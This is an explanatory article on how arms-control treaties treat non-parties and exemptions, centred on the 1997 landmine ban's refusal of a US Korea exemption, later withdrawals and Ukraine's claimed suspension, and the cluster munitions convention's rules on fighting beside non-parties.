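# Exemptions and non-signatories in international arms-control treaties

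## What a treaty can require of a state that has not joined

An arms-control treaty is a written agreement in which states accept limits on a weapon. Some treaties ban the weapon outright, while others cap its numbers or restrict how states may test, sell or use it. These limits bind only the states that consent to them. The states that hold the weapon tend to be the least willing to give it up, so negotiators have often had to choose between concluding a treaty without them and offering them special terms to join.

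A state outside a treaty, called a non-party or an outsider, may keep the weapon while its rivals give theirs up. Their restraint makes it safer although it has given up nothing, and this gives the members a reason to reconsider. *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control*, a survey of the law in this field, describes this concern for nuclear weapons. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from five to nine, and if China, India and Pakistan stay outside any binding limit on their arsenals, the states that have promised not to build such weapons may fairly ask whether the promise still serves them. Supporters of a treaty therefore care a great deal about holdouts, the particular outsiders whose membership would change the treaty's value.

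### How a state joins

The governing rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (official British text, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which was concluded in 1969 and came into force in January 1980. Article 4 limits the Convention to later treaties, so it does not cover the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. This exclusion matters less because the Convention codifies customary law, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre. Customary law is unwritten law that develops from what states do and binds them even without a treaty.

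Joining usually takes two steps. A representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, which is the formal act of consent to be bound. A state that did not sign can often join in one step, called accession. Even after a state joins, the treaty does not enter into force until the conditions in its text are met. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth state joined. If the text sets no conditions, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires every state that negotiated the treaty to consent first, so any one of them can hold it up. A state becomes a party only when it has consented and the treaty is in force for it.

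A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is a signatory, and the treaty's rules do not yet apply to it. It may remain a signatory indefinitely. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II agreement on long-range nuclear arms in 1979, but it never came into force because the United States did not ratify it.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The Convention does not list such acts, and the duty appears narrow. If a treaty banned a weapon, a signatory that merely kept its existing stock while its parliament debated ratification would probably not breach Article 18, but one that rushed to build a large new stock might. A signatory can also easily end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

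### The third-state rule

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it (a "third State") unless that state consents. Under Article 35, a duty arises only if the parties intend it and the third state accepts it expressly and in writing. Under Article 36, silence is enough for a right, because the third state is presumed to assent until it indicates otherwise.

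India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, has relied on this principle for years. In a letter to the UN Security Council, India (2004) declared that it could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. It went further in its statements on draft General Assembly resolutions, arguing that even a call on outsiders to join the NPT was at odds with the principle of free consent (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*, 2024). That claim is weaker than the one in the letter, because a resolution that urges a state to join leaves it free to refuse, and General Assembly resolutions are not normally binding.

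Article 34 also leaves parties free to bind themselves in their dealings with outsiders. The nuclear-armed parties to the NPT, for example, promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers outsiders as well as members. An outsider takes on no duty, but it can no longer get the weapons from those parties. Limits on trade with non-parties rest on the same reasoning.

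### Customary law and the persistent objector

A treaty rule can still bind a state that has not joined the treaty if the rule becomes customary law, a possibility that Article 38 expressly preserves. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that works on codifying international law, set out the test in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A rule is custom only if states both follow it as a general practice and accept it as law, meaning that they regard it as obligatory and not just habitual.

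A treaty may restate an existing custom, give definite form to one that is still developing, or lead to a new one. A new weapons ban can usually bind states that have not joined only in the third way, and the Commission warns against assuming lightly that this has happened. It relies on a 1969 judgment of the International Court of Justice, which required practice to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and to include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. The parties' conduct among themselves is weaker evidence of custom than the conduct of states outside the treaty, since the parties may simply be complying with it.

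This test favours states that possess the weapon. They are presumably the states that a ban specially affects, and if they stay out of the treaty and carry on as before, practice is not uniform. When the Court considered nuclear weapons in 1996, it found that continuing adherence to deterrence was an obstacle to a customary ban on their use. *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* doubts on similar grounds that the 2017 nuclear ban will ever become custom. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Chatham House briefing paper (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), reported that lawyers did not regard the main nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as generally constituting customary law. But custom forms rule by rule, so a treaty's ban on using a weapon could bind every state even if its inspection system bound only the parties.

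If a customary rule does form, a state that objected while it was forming is exempt for as long as it maintains its objection. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. Under the strict conditions in the United Nations commentary, the state must object clearly, tell other states, and repeat its objection whenever silence would suggest that it had given up. An objection first made after the rule has formed has no effect. In the commentary's example, some states held out for territorial waters of three, four or six miles as a twelve-mile limit gained support.

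India could cite its statements on the NPT as a record of objection if anyone claimed that customary law now forbids new nuclear arsenals. Customary law is therefore most likely to bind non-parties that do not hold the weapon and never objected, and much less likely to bind the states that a treaty's supporters most want to restrain.

### Binding decisions of the Security Council

Unlike treaty negotiators, the UN Security Council can bind every UN member, regardless of which treaties each has joined. It can do so under Chapter VII of the UN Charter once it has found a threat to international peace. It ordinarily uses this power to deal with a particular conflict or government, but in April 2004 its fifteen members voted unanimously for *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which is closer to general legislation.

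The resolution aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from "non-State actors", meaning people or organisations that act without a state's lawful authority. Every state must refuse to support their attempts to get such weapons and must pass and enforce laws against those attempts. It must also account for and guard the relevant materials and control their export. These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, just as they do to its members.

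The Council did not, however, order any state to give up its own weapons or join a treaty, and it provided that the resolution would not alter the rights and obligations of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. Several governments were still uneasy. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst record India's complaint that the Council was assuming legislative powers, and Pakistan's fear that the mention of Chapter VII might authorize the use of force. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new decision. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

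India later accepted the resolution in practice. In a statement to the committee that monitors the resolution, India (2024) described its "robust" system of laws and export controls for carrying it out. Because this is India's own account, it is better evidence that India accepts the duties than that it performs them well. It suggests that a state outside a treaty may accept rules against spreading a weapon long before it accepts limits on its own stock.

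The Security Council cannot impose a rule that any of its five permanent members vetoes, and these are the same five states whose nuclear weapons the NPT recognises. The United States and Britain discussed early versions of Resolution 1540 between themselves, then settled a draft with the other three before the elected members received it. Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts for the Secure World Foundation, and concludes in *Evolution of Treaties* that the Council is generally not relevant to most arms-control agreements, though it is occasionally used in the nuclear field.

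### Exemptions and reservations

Because the law offers few ways to compel a state that has not joined a treaty, negotiators often try to make joining easier. One way is to include an exemption, a provision that lifts the treaty's rule for a state, a use or a period. The NPT forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets its parties divert dangerous agents and toxins to peaceful purposes instead of destroying them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries extra time before its limits applied.

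A reservation can have an effect similar to an exemption's, but one state makes it alone, by declaring when it signs or joins that some provision will not apply to it, or will apply differently. The other parties can only accept the reservation or object to it, whereas negotiators have to agree on the wording of an exemption. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, a party that does not object within twelve months normally counts as having accepted the reservation. Even if a party objects, the treaty still applies between the two states unless the objector definitely declares otherwise.

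Under the Convention, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A permitted reservation applies in both directions. If state A reserves the right to ignore a clause in its dealings with state B, then B may ignore that clause to the same extent in its dealings with A. This suits rules about how states treat each other. Several states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare with reservations that left them free to use such weapons against states that had not joined.

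Letting parties respond in kind to a reservation works badly in a ban on possession. A state cannot destroy its stock with respect to one party and keep it with respect to another, so a single reservation would reduce every member's security, and responses in kind would only increase the number of weapons. This is probably the best argument for forbidding reservations altogether, as the 2017 nuclear ban and the 1997 landmine ban both do. But a government with one serious objection must then accept the whole text or stay out.

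### Why states stay out

Bennett found that governments deciding whether to join an arms-control treaty usually give security more weight than the diplomatic and economic benefits, and that they treat arms control mainly as a way to improve their position relative to other states. In a letter reported by The Hindu, India called nuclear weapons "an integral part of India's national security" and ruled out joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

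In the same letter, India also insisted on "non-discriminatory" disarmament, objecting that it would have to disarm while five other members would not. It is hard to tell how much this second reason influenced India, because a government that wants a weapon for its security has every incentive to talk about fairness instead. India has also stayed out of the 2017 nuclear ban, which puts the same prohibition on every member. That is only a partial test of how much the unequal terms mattered, because India's condition was disarmament that is global as well as equal, and the five have not joined the ban either.

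Some governments doubt that others will comply. A state that disarms while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if neither had joined. Bennett's interviews suggest that a treaty can work without trust where it serves each side's interests, but that parties begin to doubt one another when they lack dialogue and well-verified information. The Biological Weapons Convention is weak in this respect because its parties have never agreed on a way to verify compliance.

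Some states do not object to a treaty's rule but stay out because of the cost of carrying it out. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected many developing countries to struggle with the laws and controls that Resolution 1540 requires, even if they were willing to adopt them, and a new treaty can impose a similar burden. Money and technical help can solve this problem more easily than they can reduce a state's fear of its neighbours.

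A state may also stay out of a treaty to free-ride, since it will benefit from the others' restraint anyway. This works only if the others will keep to the treaty without it. A minor state can usually count on that, but a major possessor of the weapons often cannot, because its absence may stop its rivals from joining.

A state that has joined a treaty may leave on whatever terms the treaty provides, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. If the treaty has no such terms, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that leaves must still comply with the customary law that applies to it.

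## How the landmine ban refused an exemption to the United States

The governments that wrote the 1997 landmine ban refused a US request to keep using anti-personnel mines in Korea, even though an exemption might have persuaded the United States to join. These mines explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them. The treaty, often called the Ottawa Convention or the Mine Ban Treaty, entered into force in 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined it.

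### A negotiation outside the consensus forum

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already restricted how armies could use mines. Its parties met in 1995 and 1996 to tighten the rules by consensus, as is usual in disarmament talks, and many of them thought the result too weak. Kirkey, in *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*, describes how eight dissatisfied states, including Canada, Norway and Mexico, began meeting separately in January 1996. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, joined them. That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to agree on a clear ban by December 1997. The talks that followed became known as the Ottawa Process.

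The United States supported a ban in principle. President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of landmines in 1994, and in May 1996 he promised to remove "dumb" mines, which stay live indefinitely, from the US arsenal by 1999. He exempted more than a million of them meant for the defence of South Korea. He also kept "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, until the military had an alternative or governments had agreed on a ban.

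The United States wanted to negotiate a landmine ban in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 61 members included Russia and China. But the Conference decides by consensus and could not agree even to begin formal talks. Leklem reports in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that this deadlock kept the United States from taking a leading role. On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final session of the Ottawa Process, the United States announced that it would join.

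That session opened in Oslo on 1 September with 90 states as full participants and 32 as observers. Any change to the draft needed the support of two-thirds of the participants, or about sixty states. Under consensus, the United States could have blocked a text it disliked, but here it needed that majority for every change it wanted.

According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), the conference chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, and his assistants judged where the majority lay and moved on without holding a vote. African states, which made up about a third of the participants, wanted an immediate ban without exceptions and were numerous enough to deny any US proposal two-thirds support. Some of them, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world.

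### What the United States asked for

The best-known request was for an exemption that would have let the United States keep stockpiling and using anti-personnel mines on the Korean peninsula.

The United States also asked for a change to the definition of a mine. Some US weapons scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so that the smaller mines stop soldiers from clearing the larger ones. The draft treaty did not ban anti-tank mines, and it let them carry an "anti-handling device", a mechanism that sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. The device had to be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States proposed adding the words "or near". The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* explains that this would have made the anti-personnel mines in three US systems count as anti-handling devices, so they would have remained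 legal. One negotiator told Velin that the change would relabel the mines without changing what they were.

The United States also sought more time, proposing that the treaty enter into force only after a majority of the states that made and used mines had ratified it, or else that parties be allowed to defer some of its provisions for nine years. It also asked for stronger checks on compliance and, according to Velin, a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked.

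When the other delegations refused to exempt Korea, the United States dropped that demand and concentrated on the nine-year deferral, which would have let it keep its Korean stockpile for that period. The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss abandoning every demand except the deferral. The Campaign and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced the idea. The United States then withdrew from the talks without forcing a vote it knew it would lose. On 17 September Clinton announced that he would not sign, and the next day the conference adopted the text.

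A US military press report, *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (Garamone, 1997), still listed a Korean exception and the nine-year transition as the two concessions Washington had wanted. In practice the two were similar, because the transition would have worked as a Korean exemption with an end date.

### Why each side held firm

Clinton said that the mines were a key part of the defence against a large North Korean army across the border, and that they endangered no civilians where they lay. In *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that mines would slow an invading force until other weapons could reach it. Pentagon officials also told the newspaper that the United States kept its own Korean mines in warehouses and would lay them only if an attack seemed imminent. It therefore needed permission to store them in peacetime as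 much as to use them in a war.

South Korea welcomed Clinton's decision, but opinion in the United States was divided. Some officials in the State Department and the White House thought staying out would do too much human and political harm. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, supported a ban.

The argument about smart mines was harder for the treaty's supporters to dismiss. Smart mines usually destroyed themselves within 48 hours, and the Los Angeles Times reported that they rarely hurt civilians. Analysts told the newspaper that negotiators were still reluctant to exempt an expensive weapon made mainly by the United States while banning the cheap mines that poor countries could make themselves. An exemption for smart mines might have been defensible on humanitarian grounds alone, but it would have looked like a special rule for rich countries.

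Leklem reports that supporters of the ban also warned that the US changes could encourage other states to propose their own amendments. At Oslo, Venezuela wanted to keep a right to use mines when its security and territory were in serious danger. Kuwait complained that the text ignored the security needs of some states, and Japan wanted parties to be able to defer their obligations. Chile, Spain and Finland asked for much more time to destroy their stocks. If the conference had granted the United States an exemption because of North Korea, it would have had difficulty refusing these governments.

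It was also doubtful how much a concession would achieve. Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, however much other states weakened it for the United States. Australia, Germany and Spain would support some of the US demands, but the majority preferred a strict rule. Axworthy said afterwards that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for US participation.

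*Networking for the Ban*, a study of the campaign's network, adds a less direct explanation. It argues that a few central actors had disproportionate influence over the agenda, and that this helped the complete prohibition prevail over proposals that treated some mines as legitimate weapons.

### What the treaty does permit

Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The ban on helping matters greatly to a state whose ally still relies on these mines. Article 3 allows two exceptions. A party may keep or transfer mines to develop methods of finding, clearing and destroying them and to train people in those methods, and it may transfer mines for destruction.

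Article 3 limits the training stock to "the minimum number absolutely necessary", and the Campaign objected to the lack of a specific figure. Several delegations took the phrase to mean a couple of thousand mines per country, but an observer recalled Italy saying in another forum that it would mean 200,000. The exception therefore relied heavily on the parties' good faith.

The deadlines are more generous than the exceptions. A party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear the mines already in its ground. If it cannot finish clearing in time, it may ask for up to ten more years, which the other parties grant by majority vote. It may later ask again. The negotiators allowed this much time because clearance can be slow. Mozambique may have had as many as three million mines in the ground and had removed only about 30,000 in five years.

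The conference refused the United States a nine-year deferral but gave mined countries ten years to clear their land, with the possibility of extensions. A country with an extension may not lay new mines while it clears the old ones, whereas the US deferral would have preserved a stock for future use. Any party with mined land may request an extension, so the provision favours no particular state.

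Article 19 of the treaty bans reservations, so the United States could not sign and then exempt Korea unilaterally. Article 20 lets a party withdraw, but it must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and the withdrawal takes effect only six months after the UN receives it. The United States had wanted a right to withdraw when attacked. Instead, the conference adopted a rule that a party in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. This rule stops a government from abandoning the ban during a war, when it is most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that expects a war a reason to withdraw early.

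### US policy outside the treaty

In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. Clinton refused to sign but promised to reach much the same result by other means. He directed the Pentagon to find alternatives that would let the United States stop using smart mines by 2003, with replacements in place in Korea by 2006. He also said the United States had already destroyed 1.5 million dumb mines and would destroy another 1.5 million by 1999. The Pentagon did not find alternatives that would have let the country join.

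The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022) describes later presidents' policies. In 2004 George W. Bush restricted dumb mines to the Korean border zone and set 2010 as the end of their use there, but he kept the smart ones. Barack Obama's administration went much further in 2014, saying it would produce or acquire no more anti-personnel mines, would not use them outside the Korean Peninsula, and would destroy any stocks not needed to defend South Korea. The State Department said it was looking for a way to join the treaty while keeping U.S. commitments to South Korea. Months earlier, according to the Heritage Foundation (2022), the country's highest-ranking officer, General Martin Dempsey, had called these mines "an important tool" for the armed forces.

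In January 2020 Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy of allowing landmine use only in Korea. Commanders could then authorise self-destructing mines anywhere in the world when they judged it necessary in major or exceptional operations. Joe Biden restored Obama's policy in June 2022, when an official put the US stockpile at about three million mines.

In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine under what it called a "limited exception" to its policy against transfers (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). If the United States had been a party to the treaty, sending them would have broken it. Ukraine was a party, so it could not lawfully accept the mines for use, but the treaty had no means of stopping a non-party from offering them.

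On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo that reversed Biden's landmine policy. According to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report published in the Daily Herald, the memo ended the geographical limit and gave commanders authority over the use of mines. It also allowed US stocks to be destroyed only if they were "inoperable or unsafe" and called for a new policy within 90 days. Mines that aircraft or artillery scatter would still have to destroy and deactivate themselves.

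US landmine policy has changed far more often than US conduct. The Stimson Center counts seven policy statements since 1996, but found that US forces had used only one anti-personnel mine since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. They may have used more in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the Campaign's yearly report, lists the United States as a "possible" user, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The evidence is photographs of mines from the Gator system, which drops anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The 1997 argument over "or near" was about this kind of weapon. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* could identify only anti-tank mines in the photographs, which are mines the treaty does not ban.

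### Did the ban change the behaviour of outsiders?

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can put social pressure on states that have not joined it by changing what other governments and the public regard as acceptable. He concludes that the landmine ban produced widespread changes in behaviour among its parties and outsiders, including the United States.

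Bower's later article, *Entrapping Gulliver*, tries to explain why Obama's government accepted almost the whole ban despite long military opposition. He calls the mechanism rhetorical entrapment. US officials had said publicly that they shared the goal of ending the harm from mines. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept pointing to the gap between those words and US policy, and successive administrations made concessions to reduce the criticism.

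US policy up to 2014 fits this account fairly well, but some of the restraint is older than the treaty. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991, and Clinton announced the withdrawal of most dumb mines in May 1996, months before the Ottawa conference. The campaign against mines was already under way by then, so these dates do not refute Bower's argument about social pressure, but they make it hard to credit the treaty itself with all the change. The military may also have given up a weapon it had little use for.

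The reversals of 2020 and 2025 are a more serious problem for Bower's account. Entrapment works only on a government that minds being called inconsistent, and one that openly values the mines is much less open to that charge. According to an E-International Relations review of his book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower himself cautions that the shift is not universal and that some outsiders use alternative legal frameworks to avoid the treaty. Still, if the ban ever became customary law, years of near-compliance would probably make it hard for the United States to call itself a persistent objector outside Korea.

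Other states outside the treaty have changed less. Human Rights Watch (2026), which helped to write *Landmine Monitor 2026*, lists new use by Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Fifteen states that have not joined either make the mines or keep the option of making them. *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report on Boursorama, cites the Monitor's finding that Ukraine has seen the most extensive use of mines in decades. Social pressure seems to have worked best on the United States, which already sympathised with the treaty's aim and rarely needed the weapon.

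### The treaty in 2026

The treaty's effect on its parties is easier to see. Human Rights Watch reports that the treaty has 162 parties, of which 157 say they hold no stockpile. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, though Greece and Ukraine have missed the deadline for doing so. Thirty-two countries have cleared all their known minefields. These figures come from organisations that campaign for the ban, and many rely on governments' own reports. Even so, 55 million mines is many times the stock the United States still held in 2022.

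Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first parties to withdraw from the landmine ban, submitting their notices between 27 June and 20 August 2025. All five governments said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation. Because none of them was at war, their withdrawals took effect six months after notice, by December for the three Baltic states and in early 2026 for Finland and Poland. Lithuania had already left the separate treaty on cluster munitions.

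At a meeting in December 2025, the remaining parties expressed "regret". Abramson reports that New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this wording was too weak.

Two of the departing states have since announced large purchases. According to The National, Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers. Its officials have discussed placing them along the border and exporting them to allies. Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028.

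The military case for these plans is open to dispute. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told Portal Obronny, in *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób*, that Poland had relied on the supposed lessons of Ukraine without presenting data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops there. Amnesty opposes the mines, but a government that reverses such a commitment can reasonably be expected to publish this evidence if it has it.

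Lebanon, by contrast, acceded to the treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict. It had shown interest since the early 2000s but had cited its security situation as an obstacle. Human Rights Watch reported that May that the treaty would enter into force for Lebanon on 1 November. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025. Lebanon said in 2009 that it had never produced or exported such mines, so it probably gave up less by joining than Poland would have by staying.

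### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did, because it was already at war and a withdrawal would have taken effect only when the fighting ended. Instead, it announced on 18 July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drones.

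Heorhii Tykhyi, a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry, defended the decision in remarks reported by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. He relied on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. He argued that Russia follows no rules at all, and that what happened in towns such as Bucha shows what occupation means for residents. He denied that Ukraine was claiming a right to copy Russia's violations, and said the purpose was to protect Ukrainians now. He added that security in the region had changed so fundamentally that five other states had taken similar steps.

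This argument has considerable moral force, since the treaty holds the victim of an invasion to a rule that the invader never accepted. But the legal argument is weak. The right of self-defence determines whether a state may fight, not which weapons it may use. Parties promised never to use these mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty has no provision for suspension. The exit rule is perhaps the clearest obstacle, because it would achieve almost nothing if a party at war, unable to withdraw, could suspend the same obligations instead.

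General treaty law does not obviously help Ukraine either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach, but Russia is not a party to the landmine ban and so cannot have breached it. The Vienna Convention also allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, which Tykhyi's remark about regional security resembles. That ground is narrow, and the parties must not have foreseen the change. The states that negotiated the landmine ban plainly foresaw that a party might go to war, because they wrote a rule for it.

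Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia sent formal objections to the UN Secretary-General, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At the December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the parties declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". According to an article in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, they worried that if a party could suspend this treaty because a war was going badly, the same reasoning would apply to the Geneva Conventions and the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

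The parties had no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and they asked it only "to further engage" with them. Their declaration did prevent the suspension from being treated as an accepted precedent. Ukraine therefore remains a party in breach of the treaty, while Poland and Finland may lawfully prepare to use the same weapon because they withdrew in time.

### Would a Korea exemption have brought the United States in?

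An exemption for Korea probably would not have been enough to get the United States to sign in 1997. The United States also wanted to protect its mixed anti-tank systems, which it might use anywhere, and it kept negotiating over other demands after dropping the one about Korea. Close observers told Velin that its position had barely changed in a year and a half and that it was not ready to sign. Even if Clinton had signed, two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve ratification. The military opposed giving up the mines, and the Senate might well have agreed.

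Later US policy makes the case for the exemption look stronger. Obama's policy from 2014 and Biden's from 2022 applied the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. So for about nine of the years between 2014 and 2025, the United States was already doing most of what a treaty with a Korean exemption would have required.

An exemption would have needed careful wording. By 2022 South Korea owned all the minefields in the border zone, and US officials still said the United States could not join the treaty, because a party may not "assist" anyone in using mines and the two armies would fight together. But the Stimson Center argues that the handover to South Korea removed the obstacle. If the officials were right, an exemption would have had to cover both US mines and US help to South Korea in using its own.

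Domestic support was also weak. When Biden adopted the Korea-only policy in 2022, the senior opposition members of four congressional committees wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about it. The first Trump administration had already rejected the geographical limit, and the second did so again. If the United States had joined with a Korean exemption, it might therefore have withdrawn by now, as five European parties did. To withdraw, it would have had to give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties, whereas Hegseth needed only to sign a memo to reject the limit.

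The direct benefit of US membership would have been modest, because US forces hardly used the mines. The United States would have had to destroy any mines it did not need for Korea, and it could not lawfully have sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Membership might also have put more pressure on other countries outside the treaty, though the delegates at Oslo did not expect it to influence Russia or China.

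The exemption the United States wanted would have written into the treaty the principle that a dangerous border justifies mines. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states made essentially that argument when they left. Perhaps a similar exemption would have kept them in the treaty, still bound not to export mines or use them elsewhere. But these states are most likely to want mines on their dangerous borders, and other states with hostile neighbours could have asked for the same terms. A treaty on those terms probably would not have led to the destruction of 55 million mines, although nobody can test this.

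The nine-year deferral was the better offer because it had an end date and did not give one country permanent special treatment. But it depended on the Pentagon finding a substitute in time. If counted from the treaty's entry into force in 1999, the deferral would have ended in 2008. In 2022, Biden was still directing the Pentagon to look for alternatives that would allow the United States to join.

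## Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons bans made without the main possessors

The governments that banned cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017 modeled their treaties on the Ottawa Process. Both times they agreed on strict terms without the states that relied most on the weapon.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode when they land and can kill people years later, as landmines do. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed the problem for years but failed to agree on a text in nearly seven weeks of negotiations in 2008. By then, a separate group of states had met in Oslo and committed to concluding their own treaty by 2008. They adopted it in Dublin in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010.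 The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined it.

### The weapons the cluster ban leaves out

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bars each party from ever using, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, or helping anyone else do so. Each party has eight years to destroy its stock, though the other parties may extend the deadline. The convention does not allow reservations.

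The definition in Article 2 excludes a munition from the ban if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each of them meets four conditions. The submunition must weigh more than four kilograms and be designed to detect and attack a single target. It must also have an electronic mechanism to destroy itself and a second feature that makes it permanently inoperable, for example when a battery runs out. Some "sensor-fused" weapons, whose submunitions search for a vehicle instead of exploding wherever they fall, meet these conditions. The American M26 rocket does not qualify because it scatters 644 submunitions.

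The landmine negotiators refused to exempt mines that destroy themselves, partly because only rich countries could make them. The cluster convention is open to a similar complaint, since its ban excludes sensor-fused weapons, which few states can build or buy. But the exclusion requires much more than a self-destruct device. It is easier to defend than an exemption for one country's border because any party may use it and it covers only weapons that avoid both causes of civilian harm, wide scatter and unexploded remnants.

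### Fighting beside a state that has not joined

Many of the states that wanted the cluster munitions ban were military allies of the United States. US diplomats did not attend the negotiations, even as observers, but leaked cables show that they lobbied allies about "interoperability", the ability of parties and non-parties to fight together, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The landmine ban has no article on this subject, and US officials later cited its rule against assisting others in prohibited acts as an obstacle to joining.

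Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions governs how parties deal with states outside the treaty. A party must urge those states to join and make its "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It may take part in military operations with states that might use the weapons, but it may not use, stockpile or transfer them itself, or expressly request their use where the choice of munition is "within its exclusive control".

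If a commander from a state party calls for air support and an American pilot decides which bomb to drop, the last prohibition does not apply, because the commander does not control the choice. It is less clear whether the call counts as helping someone to use a banned weapon, which Article 1 forbids.

Wareham (2024), in *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions 12th Meeting*, argued on behalf of the Cluster Munition Coalition, a group of campaigning organisations, that Article 21 protects only mere participation. On this view, a party may not store or transport an ally's cluster munitions, help to plan their use, or agree to rules of engagement that allow it. Her best argument is that a treaty cannot sensibly oblige a party to discourage an act and also let the party encourage it. The wording also gives the other side some support, because the permission applies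 "notwithstanding" Article 1 and the list of things it does not authorise omits assistance. Wareham said that most parties and signatories seemed to share the Coalition's view but that a few did not.

Article 21 is therefore an exemption for the parties, but it also benefits the United States, a non-party, which could maintain its alliances as before without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

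### American shells on German soil

The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) counts at least seven transfers by October 2024, despite a US moratorium on such exports dating from 2009. Neither country is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so it did not forbid either of them to take part in the transfers. Germany is a party, and its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said it opposed them.

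In July 2024 the German broadcaster ARD reported that some of the shells had come from a US Army depot at Miesau, in western Germany, and had travelled through Germany and Poland to Ukraine. According to Human Rights Watch, a US Army spokesperson confirmed in writing that the depot held two types of cluster shell. A Pentagon spokesman declined to discuss the shipments but did not deny them. German officials said they could not confirm that the shells were there and knew nothing of any transit, although the US Army spokesperson said German forces received documents listing each shipment's contents.

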